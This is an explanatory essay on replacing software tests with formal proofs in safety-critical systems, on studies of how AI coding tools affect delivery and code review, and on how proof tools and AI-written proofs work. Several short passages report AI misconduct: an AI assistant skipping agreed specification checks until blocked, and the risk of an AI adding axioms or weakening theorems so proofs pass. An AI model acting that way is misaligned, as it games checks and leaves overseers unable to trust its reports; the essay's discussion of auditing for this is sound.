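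An aircraft's computer runs machine code that a compiler produces from the source code, and a faulty compiler could introduce an error even if the source code has been proved correct. A developer who replaces tests of the machine code with a proof about the source therefore has to show that the proved properties still hold after compilation. One way is to use CompCert, a C compiler with its own proof of correctness. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) reports that in early 2026 CompCert became the first compiler to earn this kind of certification credit in critical avionics software, for a computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. AbsInt sells the compiler, but the announcement describes a real change in which tests a developer can skip.

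### Paris Métro line 14

Rail engineers were using proofs in place of some tests well before DO-333. In the 1980s, the Paris transport operator RATP had doubts about the software for a new train-control system and asked for a mathematical model of the existing code. Bonvoisin (2017), in *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP*, reports that this work uncovered about 20 unsafe scenarios, which the engineers corrected before the system entered service in 1989. RATP then decided to use formal methods more systematically.

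The driverless line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in 1998, and its developers wrote all of the safety-critical software with the B method. In B, engineers begin with an abstract model of what the software must do, including the properties that must always hold. They add detail in steps until a tool can translate the model into an ordinary programming language, in this case Ada. At each step, another tool generates proof obligations, logical statements that must be true for the more detailed model to conform to the more abstract one. Proving all of them shows that the final model satisfies the properties in the first one.

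A mailing-list post, *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, reports that the project's software had 86,000 lines of Ada and 27,800 proof obligations. Tools proved about 92% of these automatically. People had to guide the proofs of the other 8.1%, about 2,250, which took 7.1 person-months, or roughly 15 proofs per person per working day. Bonvoisin puts the software at 150,000 lines of Ada, and neither account explains the difference.

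Seven person-months is very little for software of this size, but the figure covers only the guided proofs. It excludes the work of writing the models and deciding which properties mattered.

The developers reported finding no bugs after completing the proofs, either in later tests or in service. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) quotes RATP's Claude Hennebert, who said in 1998 that the software was "almost perfect the first time". CLEARSY distributes the tool used for the proofs, and RATP had chosen the method, so both have an interest in presenting the results favorably. Still, a serious fault would probably have shown up in more than 25 years of service.

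The method saved work by removing a stage of testing. Siemens created the process for line 14 and later used it for an airport shuttle at Roissy. Atelier B's *Using B as a High Level Programming Language in an Industrial Project* (2021) describes it as building software that is correct by construction, without unit tests (tests of individual pieces of code). The shuttle's developers used B only for the safety-critical part and wrote the rest directly in Ada. On line 14, engineers still tested the complete functions, the integrated system and the trains on the track. The net saving is unknown because the published figures don't include how much work unit testing would have taken.

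### Airbus replaces unit tests

In 2002, Airbus began replacing unit tests with what it calls unit proof, starting with parts of the A380's software. It had to persuade the authorities to accept this under the old standard, and it later used the method on the A400M and A350.

In unit proof, a designer writes the requirement for each function as a contract, which states what the function may assume about its inputs and what must be true of its outputs. A programmer then writes the function in C, and a tool tries to prove that it satisfies the contract for every permitted input, so nobody has to invent test cases. Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, even with the extra work of checking the compiled code. Much of the saving comes during maintenance, when the tool can repeat the proofs after a change. They give no figure for the saving at Airbus.

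Airbus later redesigned its whole process around such contracts, aiming to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. In 2018 Brahmi and colleagues acknowledged that it hadn't met this target. They were confident of a 50% productivity gain in those phases but had no definite measurements yet. Suppose, for illustration, that design and unit verification made up 40% of a project's total cost. Halving their cost would make the whole project 1.25 times as efficient, and meeting the original target would make it 1.43 times as efficient.

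By the following year Airbus had made the process mandatory for all new avionics software it developed itself. *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2019) gives figures for three products with about 60 developers. Of 3,315 C functions, 98.5% had a proof. The developers tested the other 50 or so, along with the assembly code, which the proof tool can't handle.

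Most of the proofs needed little human work. For 10% of the functions, people had to write a loop invariant, a statement that remains true each time the program goes round a loop. Only 2.3% needed someone to guide part of the proof by hand. Each developer took a 12-day training course before starting. The work was far less demanding than the PhD-level labour Kleppmann described, mainly because each proof concerns one small function rather than a whole system. According to the slides, the projects kept to their schedules, but no measured cost saving is given.

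If the tool already proves most functions without assistance, an AI that writes proofs can't save Airbus much time on them. AI could save more time by writing the contracts, though people would then have to check them. The largest gain might come from using AI to prove things that Airbus still tests. Its high-level requirements were in ordinary language, so engineers had to test whether the functions worked together to satisfy them. In 2009, Souyris and colleagues knew of no cost-effective way to prove that a whole avionics program met such requirements.

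At the aircraft maker Dassault, the saving from automatic analysis depended on repeated releases. Moy and Ledinot describe flight-control software for Falcon business jets in which a few hundred conditions had to hold even with abnormal inputs. Engineers used to spend about a person-month per release arguing by hand that these conditions held. Setting up an automatic analysis also took about a person-month, so Dassault saved nothing on the first release. After that it saved roughly a person-month per release, until a major change to the algorithms required an expert again. This kind of saving becomes more valuable if AI leads companies to change their software more often.

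### What remains, and who may write the code

Even with complete proofs, engineers would still have to do the hazard analysis, because nobody can write a requirement about a danger that nobody has noticed. Moy and Ledinot say that, in practice, errors found in systems in service tend to be in the requirements, not the code. If so, proofs about code address the smaller part of the remaining danger, though it may be smaller partly because existing checks on code are so thorough.

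Tests on the real hardware also remain. Souyris and colleagues expected the aviation standard always to require them, because someone has to check that the software and the computer work together. They also note that manufacturers often develop a new computer and its software at the same time, so the long test campaigns for the software reveal defects in the computer too. A company that replaced most of those tests with proofs might discover the hardware faults later. So even with a perfect proof tool, it would make sense to keep some tests that the proofs had made logically unnecessary.

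Then the authority has to approve the result. AI can help assemble the file, but it can't decide whether the evidence is sufficient or control how long an inspector takes.

Regulators have so far written mostly about AI inside the product rather than AI that writes ordinary code. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 covers medical devices that contain AI models, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's proposal of November 2025 covers machine learning in aviation systems. Neither was designed for a conventional C function written by an AI. In aviation, such a function still has to meet the usual DO-178C objectives, with the same requirements, tracing and tests as one written by a person.

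Under DO-178C, a company has to qualify a tool, which means showing that it works as required, if the tool replaces or reduces a required activity and nobody verifies its output. A company that puts AI-written code through every normal check therefore doesn't have to prove that the AI is reliable, but it also saves no work on those checks.

The independence rule assumes that different people develop and verify an item. It isn't obvious how the rule applies when one AI model writes the code and another copy of the same model, with the same blind spots, writes the tests. If a proof tool does the checking instead, the company can qualify that tool and use it on code from any author. Airbus qualified its first proof tool, Caveat, by running it on representative cases and checking that it gave the expected results.

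## What happened to delivery when writing code became fast

Most measurements of how AI affects software delivery come from ordinary software, such as phone apps, websites and business services. They can still test two premises of the argument for formal verification, which are that faster code generation shortens only the writing stage and that it gives people more code to check.

In September 2026, *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems*, a paper by researchers mainly at Microsoft, described the effect that Amdahl's law predicts. In the researchers' experience of a large organisation, even tenfold faster coding only modestly improved the time or throughput of the whole development process. The paper gives no measurements for this claim, and it presents the team's own system for speeding up the other stages. Other researchers have counted what developers produce.

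### Experiments on single tasks

The earliest experiments focused on individual tasks. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) reviews the research up to September 2026, including three randomised field experiments with a total of 4,867 developers. In those experiments, developers with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, got the opposite result in a trial of the tools available in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they knew well, and METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed, though *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* reports that they believed it had made them 20% faster.

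The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because agents have improved a great deal since then and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions newer data on how AI speeds up developers. But the gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed. These experiments stopped when the task was done, so they can't show how much finished software reached users.

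### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, between 2022 and 2026. Microsoft's internal records helped them identify when each developer started using AI tools. They compared each new user with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to be using AI when the new user started might have been using it privately.

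The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that work on a task alone. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three.

| Output per developer | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
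| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

If writing code had taken 23% of the work behind a release and AI had made it instant, Amdahl's law would give 1.3 times as many releases. The comparison is rough, because releases vary in size and the newer agents also do some of the later work, such as preparing pull requests. Still, 23% is not far from the sixth (about 17%) that Brooks allowed for coding.

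Demirer and colleagues also estimated how far extra code can make up for a shortage of human work. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. They estimated it at 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra human effort. Suppose the previous stage produces x times as much as before, while people put in the same effort. The standard formula for such a model gives the stage's new output, relative to the old, as

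Y = (w/x³ + 1 − w)^(−1/3)

where w is the weight of the previous stage's output. If w is one half, a value chosen only for illustration, doubling the code raises output to 1.21 times its old level, and unlimited code raises it to 1.26 times. Amdahl's law has the same form with an elasticity of 0.5, which replaces x³ with x and the power −1/3 with −1. At the same weight, it would let output double.

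The estimated bottleneck is therefore tighter than it would be under Amdahl's law, possibly because the law applies to cases where people can spend the time they save on the rest of the job. A developer who finishes writing code early can't always do that, for example because someone else has to review it.

The researchers found a similar pattern in four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four. The extra apps might be poor, or people might need longer to find them.

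Developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those who adopted it might have been about to become more productive anyway. Demirer and colleagues looked for signs of this in the weeks before adoption and found none. They also checked their method by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. The study leaves out software that companies write for internal use or sell to other businesses, and it measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads.

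### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one such business, a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to other companies. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared how each developer's monthly output changed after they started using AI with how output changed among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same.

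Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but not all of the increase was due to AI. After accounting for changes that affected the whole company in a given month, He and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied output by 1.46 for developers whose AI use was typical by April 2026. The gain was only about 12% when a developer started using AI, and it grew with use. The size of the effect is uncertain, since estimates of the average ranged from about 14% to 42% depending on the method, and the lowest ones could be due to chance.

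This is the best evidence against the view that faster writing hardly helps delivery, since each merged change had passed whatever checks the company required. Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of pull requests that added features or fixed bugs grew faster than the total. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But changes are merged before customers use them, and the study doesn't measure how useful the added code was.

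The gain also varied with the age of the project. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in projects created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. The newer projects also used more modern programming languages and tools, so age may not be the whole explanation.

The company's figures give indirect evidence on whether each feature now takes more checking. At April 2026 levels of AI use, He and colleagues estimated that the number of lines a developer changed had grown about 27% more than the number of pull requests. In the invented 100-day project, a 27% rise in verification would cancel the whole gain from writing code ten times as fast. But a longer pull request may do more as well as take longer to check, so the figures don't show how much extra checking each feature needs.

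### How the reviewers kept up

By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load per reviewer had doubled.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

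After adjusting for size, pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month. They didn't go through more rounds of corrections. The company could merge twice as much per developer while each change took longer, much as the queue model predicts when reviewers are busy.

He and colleagues looked for signs that quality had suffered. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes after merging them, and AI-written changes were no more likely to be followed by a bug fix than by a new feature from the same author. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that these measures miss many defects, as well as code that has become harder to maintain.

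The premise about added code is therefore only partly true. Developers produced much more code, but the company didn't require people to check all of it as they had before.

In public projects, by contrast, human review of agent-written code may be becoming more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined pull request histories on GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests written by agents had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests written by people.

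But 40.1% of the agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had told the agent to write them, while 21.5% of human pull requests were examined only by their author. If that developer counts as an independent reviewer, agents' work gets more independent review than human work. If not, it gets less. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that such data can't show whether human oversight is getting stronger or weaker.

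### Code that people throw away

Developers have to check an agent's code before anyone else reviews it, and they often discard it. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected sessions from public projects whose developers had agreed to record their work with coding agents. They replayed every edit an agent made and compared the result with the code the developer finally saved.

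In the first version of the data, from April 2026, which covered about 6,000 sessions, 44% of the agents' code survived into a commit. Bhati's review repeats this figure. By September the data covered almost 18,000 sessions, and the share had risen to 59%. Agents may have improved, but the mix of projects and tools also changed. The number of projects grew from 205 to 707, and the share of sessions using Anthropic's Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%.

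Developers deleted about 30% of the agents' code before committing it. In a manual check of 100 such deletions, 92 did not reappear in the commit in any form. Developers also interrupted the agent or objected to its work after half of their requests. Agents may write the discarded code very quickly, but someone still has to read it or try it out to find out that it is wrong. The study doesn't measure how long that takes.

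In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote nearly all the committed code. Developers kept 65% of its output in these sessions, a larger share than in the others, perhaps because the code was better or perhaps because they looked less closely. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per thousand committed lines in these sessions, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code. The tasks differed between the two groups, and a scanner's warning isn't always a real weakness, so the nearly fourfold difference is not a reliable measure of how agents compare with people.

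The sample consists of early users of one recording tool, and about 16% of the sessions come from the tool maker's own project. The sample also excludes sessions whose output the developer abandoned entirely, so the true survival rate is probably lower.

### What developers say about checking

Interviews and personal accounts also suggest that checking has become the slow part. *Coding with AI* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 57 YouTube videos from December 2024 to October 2025 in which software professionals described their experience, and found reports that code review was becoming a bottleneck. These are the opinions of people who chose to make or appear in videos.

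*When Review Alone No Longer Scales* rests on interviews with only five practitioners. One said that reviewing code took three to four times as long as generating it, and that two-thirds of the time now went into refining specifications. Faster writing may therefore add work both before and after the code is written. The same person said that nobody may need to understand a short-lived prototype line by line, but that people must understand every statement in a database migration.

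*When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (October 2026) describes a more detailed case. A university teacher with a software-engineering background built an exam-grading system without writing any code by hand. AI wrote the first version in three working days, and the teacher used it to grade 27 students' exams. The teacher was the developer, the user and the grading expert, and so didn't have to wait for anyone else's opinion.

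Checking still limited progress. Four features passed all the automated tests but failed in use, partly because the tests used simple stand-ins for the browser and the language model. The most serious fault made edits to one exam appear in another. Several hundred tests had missed it, and a person found it by using the system.

The AI assistant also skipped agreed checks. On one day, only 5 of 39 code changes had the required written specification. After the teacher blocked the assistant from changing the main version directly, 22 of 27 had one. This is one developer's account of one project, but it shows that a quick check does no good if an agent can skip it.

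### What AI reviewers can and can't do

If checking is the bottleneck, AI can help with it without proofs. An AI reviewer can read a change within minutes, point out common mistakes, and have the coding agent correct them before a person reviews the change. The Microsoft team built reviewing agents that use comments from past reviews to imitate particular experts. The team says these agents have shortened review, but the evidence so far is anecdotal, and the team still calls review a mostly open problem.

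Larger companies had automated parts of the work earlier. According to Bhati, a code author at Google spends about 60 minutes getting an average change through review after first submitting it, and an AI system there now suggests edits in response to reviewers' comments.

Meta used AI to write tests and then filtered them automatically. In one evaluation, 75% of the generated tests compiled, 57% passed reliably and 25% increased test coverage. In later trials, engineers accepted 73% of the tests the system recommended. Filtering matters because, in other research Bhati describes, many tests written by coding agents displayed what a program did without checking whether it was right.

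This help could save as much time as faster writing. Suppose review takes 15 of the 50 days of verification in the 100-day project, and AI makes it ten times as fast. That saves 13.5 days, the same as writing the code ten times as fast. If AI also shortened the other 35 days by preparing and running tests, it could save more. Demirer gave similar advice to MIT Sloan, suggesting that people look for where they spend too much of their time and see whether AI can help there.

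However, an AI reviewer's approval is only a judgement that the code looks right. A reviewer might read the pump's forty lines, find no fault, and still miss the case where a nurse changes the drug while the motor is running. A second AI model adds little if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. Bhati asks what independent evidence remains when one model writes a change and another approves it.

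A company could estimate how good its AI reviewer is by planting known faults and counting how many it finds. If the reviewer found 95 of 100, the company still wouldn't know which faults it had missed in real code, and would learn little about how well it catches kinds of fault that nobody had thought to plant. The company might accept this for a website, where it can quickly undo a bad change, but it would need stronger evidence for a drug pump.

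### Code output and research at Anthropic

AI companies also use AI to speed up their own research, and METR has assessed that speedup at Anthropic. The amount of code a company produces is a poor guide to such gains. Kwa, a METR employee giving a personal opinion, discussed what Anthropic's increased code output implies about its researchers' productivity. If coding took half of everyone's time and each result needed a fixed amount of code, then by Amdahl's law even instant coding would only double both code and results.

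A larger rise in code would mean that coding had taken more than half the time, or that people now used more code for each result. As an example of the second, one commenter on Kwa's post said that AI let their company test more product ideas in code, but that the company found good ones about as often as before.

### How much applies to safety-critical software

None of these studies covers software for aircraft, trains or medical devices. The bottleneck is probably tighter there, because manufacturers have less freedom to reduce human checking. The company that He and colleagues studied merged 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, partly by letting people comment on a smaller share of them. If it had kept that share the same, the reviews in which people did comment would have covered only about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before. An avionics company has to meet every applicable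 DO-178C objective, however much code AI writes.

Safety-critical products also often contain old code, where the gains at that company were smallest. The reassuring evidence on quality is also weaker for these products. A fault in a pump might appear only with a rare combination of drug, dose and timing, long after the 14 days in which He and colleagues looked for bug fixes. The number of reverted changes would also be weak evidence of whether such faults existed.

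Safety-critical work may suit AI better than ordinary software in one respect, because its engineers already write detailed requirements and tests, which give an agent clear goals and quick feedback. AI could also draft test cases, link requirements to code and prepare review records, tasks that take up much of the effort. But in avionics, an AI reviewer would need qualification if it replaced a required human review. If it ran before the normal review, it would save time only by removing faults that people would otherwise have to find and send back.

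## How a proof covers every execution path

A program's inputs, its branches and the timing of events determine which execution path it takes. One yes-or-no branch gives two paths, and each additional independent branch doubles the number. Sixty independent branches give 2⁶⁰ paths, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. A computer testing a million paths a second would take about 36,500 years to test them all.

Testing each path once wouldn't be enough either, because a path can work for some inputs and fail for others. If the pump divides a dose by the patient's weight, the division works for every weight except zero. Testers therefore try a sample of inputs. *How do you know that your code works?* (2025) treats each test as an attempt to refute the hypothesis that the code is correct. Each test the code passes makes the hypothesis more credible, but no number of passed tests proves it.

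### A proof in two cases

Suppose the infusion pump also limits how much of a drug a patient can receive in a day. A small function, the limiter, takes the requested dose and the amount given so far, and returns the dose to deliver:

result = min(request, LIMIT − given)

Here "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. If the limit is 10 millilitres and the patient has already had 8, a request for 1 gets 1, but a request for 5 gets only 2.

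The specification has two parts. The precondition is what must be true before the function runs: request is at least 0, and given is between 0 and LIMIT. The property to prove is that the patient never gets more than the limit:

given + result ≤ LIMIT

Either the request fits within what remains of the limit or it doesn't, so the proof needs two cases.

- If request ≤ LIMIT − given, the function returns the request. Adding "given" to both sides of the inequality gives given + request ≤ LIMIT, which is the property.
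- If request > LIMIT − given, the function returns LIMIT − given. Then given + result is exactly LIMIT, so the property holds again.

That completes the proof. If the pump stores each quantity as a 32-bit number, there could be up to 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations of a request and an amount already given. The proof covers them all because none of its steps depends on a particular value.

Neither case used the precondition, but a second property, that the result is never negative, depends on it. If a patient had already received 12 millilitres when the limit was 10, the function would return −2. The first property would still hold, since 12 − 2 = 10, but a pump cannot deliver a negative dose. The precondition ensures that request and LIMIT − given are both at least 0, so the smaller of them is too. It also keeps the subtraction within the range of numbers that the computer can store.

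Now suppose the programmer forgot about earlier doses and wrote min(request, LIMIT). Every test on a patient who had received nothing that day would pass. The proof would fail in its first case, because request ≤ LIMIT doesn't imply given + request ≤ LIMIT. The failed step also helps us find a counterexample. With a limit of 10 and 8 already given, a request for 5 brings the total to 13.

### Adding a loop

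A real pump handles many requests. The next program works through a log of requested doses and keeps a running total:

given = 0  
for each request in the log:  
    given = given + min(request, LIMIT − given)

Each request falls into one of the two cases, and any combination can occur, so a log of 60 requests has 2⁶⁰ paths. The log could also be longer, so no fixed list of cases would cover every run.

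The proof instead uses a loop invariant, a condition that must be true before the loop starts and after every round. Here the invariant is 0 ≤ given ≤ LIMIT.

At the start, given is 0, so the invariant is true as long as the limit isn't negative. Suppose the invariant is true at the start of some round. If the log contains no negative requests, the limiter's precondition is satisfied. The earlier proofs then show that the result is at least 0 and that given + result ≤ LIMIT. The new total is therefore between 0 and LIMIT, so the invariant is true at the end of the round.

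If it is true before the first round, it is true after the first, and therefore after the second, and so on for a log of any length. Mathematicians call this argument induction.

Choosing the invariant takes some thought. "given ≤ LIMIT" alone is too weak, because it doesn't guarantee that given is at least 0, which the limiter's precondition requires. "given < LIMIT" is too strong, because it becomes false as soon as a patient reaches the limit. No procedure can find a suitable invariant for every program, which is one reason formal verification used to need so much expert labour.

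### Events in any order

Running tasks at the same time also multiplies the number of paths. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. A proof can handle this much as it handles a loop, by treating every event as a step and showing that no step makes the invariant false.

The pump's original specification was that whenever the pump is running, its rate is at or below the limit for the selected drug. This is true while the pump is idle. When a nurse starts the pump or changes the rate, the code first compares the rate with the limit, so the statement stays true. Stopping the pump can't make it false. But selecting another drug while the pump is running changes the limit but not the rate, so the statement becomes false if the new limit is lower than the current rate.

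The proof therefore fails until somebody changes the code, for example by making the pump stop before it accepts a new drug. A tester might never think to switch drugs at that moment, but the proof has to cover every event in the model. It does not cover events the model leaves out, such as a power cut halfway through an update.

### How tools do this for larger programs

Dafny, a programming language Rustan Leino introduced in 2010, and Verus, a 2023 tool for Rust programs, automate much of this work. The programmer writes the precondition, the property and any loop invariants next to the code. The tool then works backwards through the program. For example, if `given ≤ LIMIT` must be true after the line `given = given + result`, then `given + result ≤ LIMIT` must be true before it. This turns a question about a program into a set of purely mathematical statements.

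An automatic solver tries to prove each statement by looking for a counterexample. For the limiter's first case, it would need numbers that satisfy both of these conditions:

request ≤ LIMIT − given  
given + request > LIMIT

Adding `given` to both sides of the first condition produces `given + request ≤ LIMIT`, which contradicts the second. The solver can conclude by algebra that no such numbers exist, without trying any. When a counterexample exists, the solver can often show it to the programmer. On harder statements, it may run out of time without an answer.

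Solvers can do this because they work with restricted kinds of mathematics. Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq can express far more, but finding proofs in them takes more work. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* calls this a deep trade-off in automated reasoning.

*veribench launch* uses binary search to show what a proof-assistant file contains. Binary search finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part it has to search. The Lean file contains the code, a few ordinary tests and the precondition that the list is sorted. It also contains proofs that any position the search returns holds the number, and that the search finds the number whenever the list contains it.

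Some teams combine the two approaches. Category Labs, which develops the blockchain Monad, verifies C++ code in Rocq with a framework called BRiCk. It has a logical rule for each kind of C++ statement and combines the rules automatically. Someone still has to supply the invariants for loops and concurrent tasks, but Category Labs has found that language models have become quite good at this.

### Why nobody has to trust the author

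Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but checking a finished one is routine. In a proof assistant, a proof breaks down into small steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. In the limiter's proof, one step adds "given" to both sides of an inequality. The proof checker confirms that a rule allows this and that the step applies it correctly. If an AI left out the second case, the checker would reject the proof, because the rule for arguing by cases requires a proof of each case.

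The author can therefore be careless or even dishonest. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes an extreme example. Andrew Wiles's proof was 129 pages long and took people months to verify. Claude wrote a Lean version in 11 days, largely on its own, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Nobody could read all of that carefully, but a mathematician who wants to rely on it only needs to read the statement of the theorem and let the checker verify the rest.

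People still have to review what they ask the checker to accept. An AI could add an axiom, a statement the checker accepts without proof, and then derive the theorem from it in one line. It could also replace the theorem with a weaker one. Lean can list the axioms behind any proof, so an added axiom is easy to spot, but noticing a weakened theorem takes more thought.

Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports looking for both problems when Claude verified the mathematics of a design called VEIL. The team never caught Claude adding an axiom to get around a difficulty, but it did find a mistake in the trusted base that had weakened a theorem. Claude had proved the stronger version anyway. The team found most of the problems only after building a special tool to audit the statements.

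Users also have to trust the software that checks the proof, and some tools require them to trust more of it than others. Dafny and Verus normally rely on a large solver, whereas Lean and Rocq rely on a much smaller kernel. The programs around that kernel can still mislead users. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows how a fault in Lean's text handling made a nonsensical proof appear checked.

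### Bad things that never happen and good things that eventually do

The limiter's property is what computer scientists call a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. This sense of "safety" is narrower than the one in "safety-critical". A liveness property is that something good eventually happens, such as an alarm sounding after the tube to the patient is blocked. A pump that never delivers any drug satisfies the limiter's safety property but is useless to the patient.

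Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) explain the difference in *Pre-QED* through the evidence that would reveal a violation. If a program breaks a safety property, it does so after a finite sequence of steps, and the violation cannot be undone. A recording of the pump up to the moment it exceeded the limit would be enough to show this. But no finite recording can show that an alarm will never sound, because it might sound just after the recording stops.

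Tests therefore can't show that a liveness property is false, let alone that it is true. Proving such a property requires a different kind of argument. For example, if the dose log is finite and nothing adds to it, the loop over it must eventually end, because the number of requests left falls by one each round and can't go below zero.

For a medical device, a guarantee that the alarm will "eventually" sound is rarely enough. If the alarm has to sound within five seconds of a blockage, the requirement becomes a safety property, because a finite stretch of execution, five seconds of silence, is enough to violate it. But the proof would then need a model of how long each step takes on the pump's hardware, which is harder to get right than the limiter's arithmetic.

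### Proof compared with random testing

The October 2026 project by Anthropic and Theorem allows a fairly direct comparison with fuzzing, because the team converted existing fuzz tests for 123 libraries into theorems. Each fuzz test is a small program that calls a library with random data. According to Lim and colleagues, each theorem is that the compiled program finishes normally for every input smaller than 64 MB, with no forbidden memory access and no failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

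Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude found bugs during the project that had gone undetected for years. Lim and colleagues add that some of these bugs appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes. Fuzzers tend to use short inputs because they can run many more of them in the same time. Many fuzzers also keep the inputs that reach new code and build variations on them, but they were still unlikely to produce one particular pattern of that length.

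The team also worked with an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) for part of the Python language. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the interpreter was written in Rust, with proofs in Verus. The team compared it with CPython, the standard version of Python, on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results matched for 99.95% of the programs, and the rest were known edge cases.

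Even 1.7 million random tests of the interpreter can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one random program in N, the chance that T independent tests all miss it is about e^(−T/N), where e is about 2.718. For a fault that affects one program in ten million, the chance that 1.7 million tests all miss it is 84%, and for a fault that affects one in a million, it is 18%. Attackers don't choose their inputs at random, so a fault this rare can still be dangerous.

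A proof rules out rare faults as well as common ones. If a program violates its specification on even one input, the theorem that it meets the specification is false, and a sound checker can't accept a proof of it. A fault can remain only if the specification doesn't forbid the wrong behaviour.

According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), 105 million fuzzing runs on Claude's partially verified Lean version of the zlib compression library found no memory errors in the library's own code. Lean's design prevents most such errors even without proofs about the program, so this result can't be credited to the proofs alone. The fuzzing also found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered.

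A proof that covers only one way of using a library can also miss a fault in the library itself. Lim and colleagues built an example with almost the same mistake as the faulty limiter. Their library reads data from a buffer in pieces, but it checks each request against the buffer's total size instead of the amount left. The fuzz test opens the buffer, reads once and closes it, and one can prove that this sequence never crashes for any input up to 64 MB. But if a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte buffer, the second read goes 16 bytes past the end.

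The proof covered every execution path of the test program, but none of those paths included a second read. Lim and colleagues propose writing a test program that can make any permitted sequence of calls to the library, so that a proof about it covers every correct use of the library. They have published such programs for 29 libraries as a challenge. These programs are harder to verify because the prover must reason about call sequences of any length.

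### Proof compared with AI review

AI reviewers look for mistakes by reading code rather than running it on millions of inputs, so they might find rare faults that fuzzing misses. Category Labs tested this on faults from its own work. Monad's computers agree on the order of transactions before executing them, and when they accept a transaction they have only the account balances from three blocks earlier. The company wanted to prove that the sender of every accepted transaction could still pay its fee. The design therefore reserves up to 10 units of Monad's currency in each account for fees.

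The first version of the design checked only the account that sent a transaction. If Alice had delegated control of her account to a program, a transaction from Bob could call that program and empty it. A transaction from Alice that the network had already accepted could then fail to pay its fee. At the time, such a failure would have halted the chain. Category Labs found the mistake while working on the proof in July 2025, before anyone had written the code. In June 2026 the company gave the same design document to Claude Opus 4.8, which missed this mistake but found another one.

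A second fault was in C++ code that read past the end of one array into the next. The two arrays were side by side in memory, so the code looked harmless. But C++ forbids this, and a compiler that relies on this rule can produce a program that gives wrong answers. Category Labs found the fault during a proof. Claude missed it in a review, even though the company had specifically asked it to look for this type of violation.

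Category Labs had proved a model of the fee check correct but had not yet proved that the C++ code matched it. The code had a bug that appeared only with certain timings and crashed one computer on a test network. Claude couldn't find the bug in repeated trials with the code and the design document. The company then supplied a formal specification of the function and asked for a proof sketch, but the one Claude wrote was false. Claude found the bug only when the company asked for a counterexample to the specification.

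Much of the benefit therefore came from the specification, before there was any proof. Category Labs now writes the specification first, asks an AI to find counterexamples, fixes the design and asks again, and only then attempts the proof. Otherwise, an AI agent may spend days trying to prove something false.

These trials are too few to show how often AI review fails, as Category Labs acknowledges, and the company chose examples in which proof had an advantage. That advantage may also be shrinking. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 missed another design fault in an ordinary review and found it only when attempting a Rocq proof. By June, Opus 4.8 found the same fault by review alone, though its training data might have included discussions of the fault.

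Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) studies a larger set of faults called logic bugs, which it defines as conflicts between what software does and the implicit rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely cause the crashes that automated tools detect. The paper compares four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best.

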